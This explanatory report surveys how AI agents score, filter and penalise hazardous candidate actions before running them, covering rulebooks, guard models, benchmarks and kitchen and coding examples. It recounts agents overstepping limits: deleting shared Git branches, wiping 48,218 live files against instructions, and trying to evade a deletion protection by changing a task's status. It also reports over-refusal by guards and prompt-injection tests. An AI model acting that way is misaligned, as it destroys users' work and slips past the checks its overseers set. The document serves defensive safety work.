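# Penalising hazardous candidate actions in AI agents' planning and selection

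## What is a hazardous candidate action, and why penalise it before it runs?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands on a computer, clicking through a website or steering a robot's arm. A *candidate action* is an action, or a whole plan, that the agent has proposed but not yet executed. It is hazardous if running it in the present circumstances could cause harm that the person who set the task would not accept, such as lost data, a leaked password or an injured child. For example, putting a knife on a table is harmless in an empty kitchen but hazardous if a small child can reach it.

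A hazard check examines candidate actions before any of them runs. It gives each one a *hazard score*, a number or label for how dangerous it seems. The system can multiply a numerical score by a *penalty weight* and subtract the result from the candidate's estimated value for the task, so that risky candidates rank lower. It can also apply a *filter*, which removes every candidate scoring above some threshold, however useful it would be. Another option is to send the candidate back with a reason, so that the agent can propose a better one. The score may come from a *rule base* (hand-written conditions that mark actions as forbidden, risky or allowed), a *guard model* (a separate model that evaluates what the agent proposes) or a *world model* (which predicts the state that an action would lead to).

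### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop used by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to a language model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single request from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the agent has only one candidate action at a time, a check can only let it run or stop it.

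Other agents propose several candidates and choose among them. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a web browser. At each step, the agent observes the current page, samples N possible next actions from the model and groups those that mean the same thing. If n(a) of the samples fall into group a, that group's vote share is p(a) = n(a)/N. Under majority voting, the agent executes the action with the largest share. In the alternative tested, a further model call (the "arbiter") is given the page and the list of distinct actions and picks one. The loop therefore has five steps: observe, propose, score, select, execute.

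Desktop agents and robots can follow the same pattern. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes agents that generate several candidate actions per step for a judge to choose from, and proposes comparing whole sequences of actions instead. RoboMonkey, one of the robot systems surveyed in *ParallelWorld* (2026), samples several movements and selects one with a model that takes in both images and text. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), the agent simulates entire candidate sequences using predicted observations, without taking any state-changing action in the real environment during the simulation.

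All of these selectors are designed to finish the task and do not by themselves measure harm. Agreement among samples is a poor substitute, since a model that tends to overreach may do so in most of its samples. A hazard check scores each proposed action for harm before it runs. That score can help rank several candidates or, if there is only one, determine whether it runs.

This report uses two examples throughout. The coding example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which drew on an internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, a branch is a separate line of work that can exist on the programmer's own machine, on a server the whole team shares, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command.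 It could instead have proposed deleting only local branches, or asking which ones the user meant. All three candidate actions respond to the request, and the bulk deletion on the server cleans up the most. Anthropic wants a check to block that deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the household example. Someone tells a robot, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The robot can go to the table and put the knife on it, or go to the table, open the drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer. Both plans get the knife out of the robot's hand, but the first is dangerous. It is also shorter, so a selector that rewards speed will favour it.

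### Why the check comes before execution

Some actions cannot be undone. Lee and colleagues note that one poor decision can put a web agent in a state from which it cannot recover, and mistakes with files are even harder to reverse. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a developer's story, from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, about a coding agent told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. While clearing out an old test environment, the agent found 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location. It followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, and also damaged the stored history that Git would have needed to restore them. The agent reported what it had done only after the damage was done.

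The story rests on one person's account. If that account is right, it also shows how hard it is to recognise a hazardous action before it runs. The agent appeared to be tidying a test folder. The hazard came from where the folders pointed, so a check that read only the text of the command would probably have let it through.

Three other safeguards are easy to confuse with this one. The first is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. Neither of the running examples contains a harmful request to refuse, because the harm comes from how the agent chooses to carry out the task. Cleaning up branches is routine, and the person discussing the knife even mentioned the child.

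Safety training changes which candidate actions the model tends to propose, and good training leaves fewer hazardous ones for a hazard check to catch. Because the check scores what the trained model proposes, developers can make it stricter or more lenient without retraining the agent.

A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach by confining the agent to an isolated space. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox also doesn't distinguish between the actions possible within it. If the job requires permission to delete one branch on the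 server, that permission may well cover the others. Physical settings, such as a kitchen with a child in it, can't be sandboxed at all.

At least one widely sold product now uses an automated check of this kind by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this applies to new sessions of its coding agent on Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

### How often capable planners choose a dangerous plan

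Checking actions for danger is useful only if good planners don't already avoid it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do by running 23 language models on DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks for robots. The main results use 1,044 of the harder tasks. Each task is written in a standard formal planning language and specifies the objects present, the starting state, the goal, and the available actions, including what each action requires and changes.

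Each task has a second version with a danger counter, d, which starts at zero. Some actions have a danger condition, a logical statement about the current state, and performing such an action while its condition holds raises d. For example, placing the knife on the table raises d only if the state includes "child near table". A plan counts as safe only if it reaches the goal and d is still zero at the end. A program checks this, so the result does not depend on another model's assessment.

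The models received facts from which a reader could infer the danger, including the child's position, but not the counter or the danger conditions. The test is whether a model given the child's position will account for it when planning, without a warning.

Gemini-3-Pro-Preview was the best planner. It failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans on 28.3%. Among the strongest models, planning skill predicted safety poorly. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking both produced valid plans more than 99% of the time, but 81.4% of GPT-5's valid plans were safe, compared with 56.7% of DeepSeek's and 48.2% of Claude-Sonnet-4.5's.

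To separate skill from caution, the researchers also computed what they call safety intention. The checking program runs each plan while granting every action whatever preconditions it lacks, then looks at whether any danger was triggered. Even a broken plan gets a verdict this way. The results by type of model were:

| Type of model | Safety intention |
|---|---|
| 18 open-source models, 3 to 671 billion parameters | 38–57% |
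| Proprietary models without reasoning (Claude-Sonnet-4.5, GPT-5.1) | 50–55% |
| Proprietary reasoning models (Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5 high) | 71–81% |

Among the open-source models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in valid plans but only 4.5 points in safety intention. Reasoning alone did not explain the top group's results, since the open-source reasoning models stayed below 57%. Zhang and colleagues suspect some combination of proprietary training and reasoning, but say three models are too few to settle it. The measure may also overrate weak models, because a plan that omits the dangerous step by mistake triggers no danger. However, the researchers checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic label every time.

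The share of tasks completed safely is close to the share of valid plans multiplied by safety intention. This suggests that larger open-source models complete more tasks safely mostly because more of their plans are valid.

A check would also have to catch social dangers, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service, which were harder to recognise than physical ones. GPT-5 completed 86.9% of the physical tasks safely, but only 63.5% of the social ones. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still almost always produced valid plans, but its safety fell by 22.9 points. In a typical task of about five actions, the safe plan was only one action longer than the unsafe one.

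The researchers built every task to contain both a safe and an unsafe route, and picked the hard set because seven reference models had struggled with it, so the 28.3% doesn't estimate how often a robot would do something dangerous in an ordinary day. A language model wrote the danger conditions, and human reviewers then rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks. The proprietary models are those available in November 2025. The planners worked from complete written descriptions, without cameras or any outside check on their plans. The study does show that a very good planner, given the relevant facts, often takes the dangerous route when one is available. It doesn't show whether the same model would spot the danger if asked to judge the finished plan.

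### False alarms, misses and base rates

A check can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a harmless action that the check flags as hazardous, such as deleting a branch that the user had named. A *miss* is a hazardous action that it lets through, such as the bulk deletion on the server. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions the check flags, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of hazardous actions it lets through. Making a check stricter generally lowers its false-negative rate and raises its false-positive rate.

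How seriously a user should take a flag depends on both error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all candidate actions that are hazardous. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are hazardous, and the check has a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%. The check stops 9 of the hazardous actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were hazardous, the same check would stop 900 of them and 90 harmless ones, so ten flags in eleven would be correct.

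Everyday coding is probably much closer to the first case. For its tests, Anthropic collected only 52 real actions in which its agent had overreached, because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to record it. These actions were hand-picked, so they don't give a base rate. A benchmark like DESPITE is at the other extreme, with a danger in every task, so a check that looks precise there could still overwhelm users with false alarms in everyday coding.

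The useful measure is *safe completion*, which means finishing the task without a hazardous step. Stopping every action would eliminate misses, but a robot that stands motionless holding the knife has not done its job, even though it triggers no danger condition.

### Origins

The idea is older than language models. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The paper proposes a constraint called *dont-disturb*, which specifies a logical condition that no action in the plan may change from true to false. Before the planner adds an action, it checks the action's effects against every such constraint. If deleting a file would violate one, the planner can make a backup first, or reject the action and look for another way. In other cases it can set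 up conditions under which the harmful effect does not occur, or establish that the constraint was already violated and the action makes nothing worse. A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires the agent to clean up after itself, but the user's goal takes priority if the two conflict.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a numerical measure of how good each outcome was, but decided against it because the planner might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. With constraints, it could stop at the first acceptable plan. But their approach required strong assumptions: the agent knows the initial state completely, nothing else changes the world, and every action has predictable effects.

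Two decades later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) approached the problem from machine learning, where an agent learns by maximising a reward. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. Designers who foresee this can attach a negative reward to breaking the vase, but they may not be able to list every breakable thing. The paper therefore discussed penalising change to the environment in general, and showed why such a penalty is hard to define. A robot penalised for every departure from the initial state will also resist changes that other people make. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but it is unclear what doing nothing means for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete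 Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviewed the research that followed and traced the difficulty to agents' models of the world, which in practice always leave something out.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) mostly concerns the reward an agent learns from, but the same penalty can apply later, when a trained agent chooses between candidate actions. The paper mentions both a preference for plans with fewer side effects, unless a large enough benefit outweighs them, and a fixed budget for the agent's impact.

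## How does a hazard score change which plan is chosen?

The preference and the budget that Amodei and colleagues mention are two of several ways to combine a plan's value for the task, V, with its hazard score, H. The same scores can lead to different choices depending on the formula. The branch-cleaning example shows this, with invented numbers:

| Plan | V | H |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete every matching branch on the server | 0.95 | 0.30 |
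| B: delete only the local copies | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| C: ask the user which branches they meant | 0.55 | 0 |

H is the probability that the plan causes harm. Without a hazard check, the agent picks A.

### Subtraction and filtering

Under subtraction, the agent picks the plan with the highest V − λH, where λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 2, an extra 0.1 of hazard cancels 0.2 of task value. Plans A and B tie when 0.95 − 0.30λ = 0.80 − 0.02λ, which gives λ = 0.15/0.28, or about 0.54. Plans B and C tie when 0.80 − 0.02λ = 0.55, which gives λ = 12.5. The agent therefore picks A when λ is below 0.54, C when it is above 12.5, and B in between, so a designer who wants B has plenty of room for error in setting λ.

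There is much less room for error in the hazard scores. Suppose the check misses that other people use the branches on the server, and gives A a hazard of 0.03. B then beats A only when λ is above 15, but C beats B whenever λ is above 12.5, so no value of λ selects B. A wins up to about 13.3, and C wins above that. This is because choosing A two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time would give the same average hazard as B (0.02) and a slightly higher average value (0.82). Either A or C must therefore score higher than B at any penalty weight.

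A filter keeps only the plans with H at or below a threshold τ and picks the one with the highest V. With τ = 0.05, it removes A and selects B. If A's score is wrongly 0.03, the same filter keeps A, but a stricter one with τ = 0.025 still selects B. A filter can therefore select plans that subtraction can't. However, it treats hazards of 0.001 and 0.049 as equally acceptable, and it leaves the agent with no plan if they all exceed the threshold. Neither rule helps if A's score is as low as B's, and generating more candidates creates more chances for such a mistake.

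### Multiplication in automated driving

The agent can also multiply V by (1 − H), which doesn't require choosing λ. A then scores 0.67, B scores 0.78 and C scores 0.55, so the agent chooses B.

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for self-driving software, uses a harsher form of multiplication. The software proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator follows it on a simplified map viewed from above. The score is:

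no-collision × on-road × (5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. If the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, the first term is 0 and so is the whole score. Hitting a static object sets the first term to 0.5. Leaving the drivable area sets the second term to 0. The formula comes from a planner that used it to rate its candidate paths, so it works as a selection rule as well as a benchmark.

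Near misses lower the score without cancelling it. The time-to-collision term drops to 0 if the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would soon hit another vehicle. Because this term is only part of the average, a near miss lowers the score by at most 5/12. A comfortable path with full progress and a near miss scores 7/12, the same as a comfortable path that keeps its distance and makes no progress. The designers had to decide which hazards should cancel the score and which ones progress could offset. The exact weights seem to matter less, since the top three entries in the benchmark's 2024 competition kept their places when the researchers weighted the averaged terms equally.

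Later work, including *ReactDrive* (2026), still uses the original formula. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) presents both this formula and a second version, which adds multipliers for driving in the permitted direction and obeying traffic lights. The second version also corrects for some false alarms. If the human driver recorded in the same scene also scored 0 on a term, the evaluator sets that term to 1 for the software (*PlanWAM*, 2026).

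If every available path ends in a serious collision, they all score 0, so the formula does not rank a collision at walking pace above one at full speed.

### Strict priorities

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, designed for cars at the company nuTonomy, that can still choose a plan when every option is bad. Each rule is a function r that gives an outcome x a violation score r(x), which is zero for full compliance and positive otherwise. A collision rule could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The car would then avoid hitting people if it could, and slow down as much as possible if it couldn't.

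A rulebook is a set of such rules ordered by importance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a more important rule that x violates less. When every rule ranks above or below every other, the car compares outcomes on the most important rule and moves to the next only if they tie. This is called *lexicographic* ordering.

Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double line. Avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line, so the car crosses. If there is an oncoming vehicle, both options end in a collision. Censi and colleagues show that a rulebook can rank collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those that others cause, which keeps the car in its lane. This ordering is based on liability, so it could lead the car to accept a more severe collision to avoid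 a minor one that would be its fault.

Designers of a rulebook can leave two rules unranked, which lets the planner choose freely between some outcomes, or give them equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum. They can also add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any existing preference, but adding one higher up may change the car's ranking of outcomes.

Under strict priority, the agent compares plans on hazard first and uses task value only to break ties. In the branch example, it chooses C because C's hazard of 0 is lower than B's 0.02. An agent like this would ask about almost everything. One remedy is to count only the hazard above some tolerance, using r = max(0, H − 0.05). B and C then tie at zero, and B wins on value. If every plan exceeds the tolerance, the agent takes the least hazardous one, whereas a filter would reject them all.

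| Selection rule | Choice with correct scores | Choice if A's hazard is scored 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest V, no check | A | A |
| V − λH, with λ = 1 | B | A |
| V × (1 − H) | B | A |
| Filter, τ = 0.05 | B | A |
| Filter, τ = 0.025 | B | B |
| Hazard first, then value | C | C |
| Hazard above 0.05 first, then value | B | A |

### A budget for expected harm

Subtracting a penalty requires choosing its weight λ in advance. A *constrained Markov decision process* instead starts from a limit on harm. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choice in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with some probability. The constrained version also gives each action a cost. The aim is to find the policy π (the agent's way of choosing actions) that maximises expected reward R(π) while keeping expected total cost C(π) at or below a budget d.

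A common way to solve this is to maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) and adjust λ along the way:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. While expected cost exceeds the budget, λ rises and hazardous actions become less attractive. When expected cost drops below the budget, λ falls.

Suppose the agent faces the same three plans in task after task, with H as the cost, a budget of 0.05 per task, η = 1 and λ starting at 0. It picks A at first and exceeds the budget by 0.25 each time. After three tasks λ has reached 0.75, so the agent switches to B. B's hazard is below the budget by 0.03, so λ falls by 0.03 per task until the agent picks A again. In the long run it picks A in about one task in nine, which brings the average hazard to 0.05. The agent meets its budget but regularly deletes branches from the shared server. If even one such deletion is unacceptable,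 the designer needs a filter as well as a limit on the average.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

A threshold can come from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, b the cost of a false alarm and c the cost of a miss. If the check blocks the action, the expected cost is (1 − p)b, because the block is a mistake only when the action is harmless. If the check allows the action, the expected cost is pc. Blocking is cheaper when

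pc > (1 − p)b, which means p > b/(b + c).

If a false alarm wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a miss wastes 190, the check should block an action when its probability of harm, p, exceeds 10/200, or 5%. If a miss would waste 1,990 minutes, the threshold drops to 0.5%. When the potential harm is very large, blocking makes sense even though most blocked actions would have been harmless.

The derivation requires p to be *calibrated*, so that about 5% of actions given a 5% probability of harm are harmful. A label such as "high risk" can't go into the formula until someone has measured how often actions with that label are harmful. The loss from a false alarm, b, also depends on what happens next. If the agent can quickly find a safe alternative, b is small and the check can be strict.

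### Small risks over many steps

A threshold that is reasonable for one action can be far too lax for a long task. Suppose a filter blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of causing harm, and an agent takes twenty steps that each have an independent 4% chance. Every step passes, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. To keep the total at 5%, the threshold for each step would have to be about 0.26%. As Bolin described, a single request to a coding agent can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which would require an even lower threshold.

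The steps may not be independent. If all twenty are risky because of the same misunderstanding, they may all go wrong together or not at all, and the total risk could be as low as 4%. A check that scores each step separately can't distinguish shared risks from independent ones. It could instead score the whole plan, or keep a running total and stop the agent when the total reaches the limit set for the task.

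Another response is to base the penalty on the worst outcomes for the whole task. *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For example, one plan might always waste an hour, while another usually wastes nothing but has a 1% chance of destroying 100 hours of work. Both lose one hour on average. In the worst 5% of cases, the first plan still loses one hour, but the second loses an average of 20, because a fifth of those cases lose 100 hours. A penalty on this figure would favour the first plan. However, the figure depends on how well the check can estimate rare disasters, and the check will usually have little data on them.

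### What the agent does after a rejection

When a check rejects an action, the agent can revise it, refuse the request, quit the task or ask the user. The right response depends on whether the hazard lies in the request itself or only in the proposed action. The agent should refuse a harmful request, but refusing to clean up old branches would leave useful work undone.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, Tri-Guard, to make this distinction. Tri-Guard reads the task, the history so far and the proposed action, then gives written feedback and one of three decisions. "Proceed" lets the action run, and "refuse" makes the agent decline the request. "Update" sends the feedback to the agent, which proposes a new action for Tri-Guard to check. After three updates without approval, the task ends and the action doesn't run.

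The researchers built Tri-Guard from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. They collected 5,288 agent tasks, had agents carry them out, and labelled each run with the correct decision. A larger model, GPT-5.4, then wrote feedback for each run, and the researchers discarded any feedback whose decision disagreed with the label.

They tested Tri-Guard on 2,040 combinations of a harmless task and an attacker's instruction. The attacker's text appeared either in the user's request or in the output of a tool. Averaged over both kinds of attack and four agents, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the results were:

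| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without the extra training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained guard could also send actions back for revision, but it usually refused them. Training therefore improved task completion mainly by teaching the guard when to send a plan back instead of refusing it, but it also let about five percentage points more attacks succeed. After 93.4% of updates, Tri-Guard needed only one more revision to decide whether to proceed or refuse, and only 2.5% reached the revision limit.

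Tri-Guard also raised refusal rates on a separate set of benign tasks, from 0–4% without a guard to 12.5–19.3% with it. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, it increased the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds. The main tests involve attacks, in which the agent can drop a foreign instruction. When a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, the danger instead comes from one reading of the user's own words, which may be harder for a guard to spot.

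#### Choosing from a pool

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the agent generate several actions, whereas Tri-Guard handles one at a time. The paper addresses agents that cause more harm as they try harder to reach a goal. In one example, an agent had to delete every task containing the word "Test" from a to-do list. When the software blocked the deletion of a protected task, the agent tried to get around the protection by changing the task's status.

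LCO first asks the model to write a short list of safety constraints for the task. The model then proposes candidate actions, five by default. GPT-4o scores them for safety, and further prompts combine good candidates and replace weak ones with different actions. Finally, GPT-4o picks the action that best balances safety and effectiveness, or halts the agent if all are clearly unsafe. The paper's stated aim is to maximise reward minus side effects, which is subtraction with λ = 1, but GPT-4o compares the actions without calculating that difference.

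The researchers tested LCO on ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which a language model simulates the tools and their responses. They compared it with two simpler methods. In Self Defense, the model judges its own action and tries again if it seems unsafe. Goal Priority is a prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of the task. GPT-4 judged how often each agent behaved unsafely:

| Agent model | No defence | Self Defense | Goal Priority | LCO |
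|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% | 7.0% | 16.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.1% | 9.8% | 14.6% | 6.3% |

Wan and colleagues say that LCO had a lower rate than the other methods on every model, but on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it only tied with the best one. Goal Priority, which is far simpler, had higher helpfulness scores than LCO on all four models. Those scores also reward an agent for stopping when it has a good safety reason, so they don't show how many tasks it finished. In a separate test, agents repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more attention. With LCO, the tweets grew more toxic in 37% of GPT-4 runs, down from 76%, but Goal Priority did better than LCO on GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5.

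The paper's figures also conflict. A second table gives results for LCO's two parts separately, the written constraints and the pool of candidates, and repeats the results for the full method. Every figure for the full method matches the main table except the rate of unsafe behaviour, which is 2.08% instead of 6.99% for GPT-3.5 and 0.69% instead of 6.99% for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues don't explain the difference, and rounding can't account for it. ToolEmu has 144 test cases, and the GPT-3.5 rates fit 3 unsafe cases out of 144 in the second table and 10 out of 143 in the main one, so they probably come from different runs or different rounds of judging.

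The conflict affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that the two parts work better together. On GPT-3.5, the rate was 6.25% with the candidate pool alone. On GPT-4, it was 2.08% with the constraints alone and 2.78% with the pool alone. If 6.99% is the correct figure for the full method, combining the parts made GPT-4 less safe and did not make GPT-3.5 safer.

A larger pool of candidates seemed to help up to a point. The rate of unsafe behaviour was 8.6% with one candidate, 4.4% with three and 4.3% with five, while model calls per task rose from 8 to 24 and then 35. All the agents in these tests ran on models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how much LCO would help an agent running on a current model.

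#### Quitting

An agent can also judge for itself that it should stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 cases, in which the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. One prompt only gave the agent the option to quit. Another required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely. The second prompt also forbade quitting if a definitely safe action was available, or if the agent could safely find out more first.

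Telling agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Quit rate with detailed instructions | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
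| GPT-5 | 11.8% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Quitting probably reduced helpfulness so little because most of these agents weren't very helpful to begin with. Without the option to quit, Claude 4 Sonnet scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness. GPT-5 scored almost 2 and was already much safer than the others, so it had less to gain from quitting. The safety score also rises whenever an agent stops before doing anything risky, whether or not it needed to stop. The link between quitting and safety would therefore appear even if agents quit too often, though Bonagiri and colleagues interpret it as a sign that agents quit the right tasks.

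#### Asking the user

In one of that study's examples, a user wants to transfer all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent that quits explains the problem and asks which address to use, so the task can continue once the user answers. Tri-Guard's tests did not allow this, because the researchers told the agents not to ask follow-up questions.

The threshold calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Suppose asking costs a, and the user always gives the right answer. Asking is cheaper than allowing the action when pc > a, and cheaper than blocking it when (1 − p)b > a. The agent should therefore ask when

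a/c < p < 1 − a/b.

If a false alarm loses ten minutes and a miss loses 190, as before, and asking the user takes two minutes, the agent should ask whenever the probability of harm is between about 1% and 80%. Below that range it should go ahead, and above it the check should block the action without asking. If users tend to approve requests without reading them, asking prevents less harm and the range shrinks.

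## What can hand-written hazard rules catch, and what do they miss?

Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* constraints were an early rule base. A rule usually has three parts. The condition is a logical statement about the current state and the candidate action, such as "the action deletes a branch on the shared server, and the user did not name that branch". The severity is a number or label for how bad the harm would be. The consequence is what the system does when the condition holds. The system can block the action, add the severity to the candidate's hazard score so that it ranks lower, or require a corrective step before the task continues.

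If several rules match one action, adding their severities could let five trivial breaches outweigh a serious one, while counting only the most severe breach ignores the rest.

### A kitchen hazard written as a rule

Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, defined six hazards in simulated kitchens, each with a corrective step. One is a metal or flammable object in the microwave. If M is the list of such objects, the rule's condition is

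h(s) = 1 if some object o in M is inside the microwave in state s, and 0 otherwise.

The remedy, R(h, s), is to take o out of the microwave. The agent must carry out the matching remedy for any of the six conditions that equals 1, and may continue with its task only when all six equal 0. The rule applies no matter how the fork got into the microwave, whereas the danger conditions in the 23-model study apply only to the robot's own actions.

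The researchers tested whether 11 models that take both images and text would act on these hazards without seeing the rules. First, a model acted as a safety judge and reported any hazard in the scene. Then a separate copy of the same model controlled the robot and chose its next action. The robot's prompt told it to deal with hazards before anything else, and included an example involving a different hazard. These are the results for two of the models when they also received a written description of the scene:

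| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro: recognised | Mitigated | Qwen 3 VL 32B: recognised | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove burner on | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 71.2% |
| Metal or flammable object in microwave | 100% | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.7% |
| Fridge open | 100% | 91.7% | 9.5% | 15.1% |
| Book, phone or paper towels in sink | 85.7% | 35.7% | 60.4% | 1.9% |
| Object on dirty floor | 92.9% | 28.6% | 82.4% | 24.3% |
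| Cabinet open | 76.5% | 11.8% | 16.0% | 4.7% |
| Average | 92.5% | 60.1% | 57.2% | 19.7% |

With images alone, Gemini's averages fell to 52.5% and 33.1%. Its figures come from only 100 examples, so each hazard had fewer than 20 scenes. The mitigation scoring was also strict, because a model had to choose the exact corrective action and label it as removing a hazard. Some of the failures may therefore be labelling errors.

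Many models recognised a hazard and then ignored it. One model reported a phone in the sink when acting as the judge, but turned on the tap when controlling the robot. Giving the robot the judge's report raised Qwen's average mitigation rate to 32.5%, although its mitigation rate for lit stoves fell to 43.7%. The judges also often reported hazards in scenes where the researchers had not put one, and Gemini did so in 87.1% of them.

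To generate correct solutions, Torres-Fonseca and colleagues wrote the rules into a conventional planning program, which cannot switch on the microwave while metal is inside. It removes every listed hazard because it has no other way to reach its goal. But it relies on the simulator's exact record of where everything is, and its rules cover only the objects on its lists. The microwave list has 11 entries, including forks, phones and eggs, but not aluminium foil. The stove rule is too broad for a real kitchen because it would also flag someone making soup.

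### Lists of tools and keywords

The simplest rules don't refer to the state. An *allowlist* names the tools an agent may use, and a *denylist* names text that must not appear in its actions. *AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a voice assistant for desktop computers that uses both. A language model turns the user's request into a plan, and a short Python function checks the plan before any step runs. The function rejects the whole plan if any step uses a tool outside a list of eleven. It also rejects the plan if the user's words or any text in the plan match one of roughly thirty patterns, such as "rm -rf" (a command that deletes folders), "sudo" (which runs a command with administrator rights) or "password".

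An allowlist blocks anything its designer did not foresee, whereas a denylist lets it through. Denylists also match an action's text rather than its effect. Under AnovaX's rules, a request to search the web for "password managers" would fail the check. In Git, `git push origin --delete old-login` and `git push origin :old-login` both delete the server's copy of the `old-login` branch, so a pattern written for the first command would miss the second.

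Sinha considers the allowlist the more important of the two, but acknowledges that it does not prevent harm done with permitted tools. For example, the assistant could use the browser to open a phishing page. AnovaX also never looks at the screen, so it can type harmless text into the wrong window, and no check on the text would prevent that. Only one of the 13 kinds of request in the evaluation was harmful, a request to delete the downloads folder, and the assistant refused it. The evaluation therefore gives no useful estimate of how often the lists miss a hazard or raise a false alarm.

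### Rules about order

Some actions are hazardous only because of what has or hasn't happened before. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can express this, using operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). The rule "never leave the room while the stove is on" becomes

G ¬(stove_on ∧ leave_room),

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, give an example that depends on order: the robot must not pick up a pie until the salmon is in the freezer. In LTL, this is

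¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer).

The system translates rules from English into linear temporal logic (LTL), joins them with "and", and converts the result into an automaton. The automaton's current state records the relevant history, such as whether the salmon is already in the freezer. If a proposed action would lead to a state from which the rules can no longer be satisfied, the system blocks it and a language model explains why, so that the agent can propose something else.

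A robot can leave the fridge open for now without breaking a rule such as "you must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", because it can still close the door later. The system therefore enforces such rules when the agent tries to finish. In one example, a robot had put a book on a shelf and declared itself done, but the system made it continue because the rules also required it to deliver the mail and visit the television.

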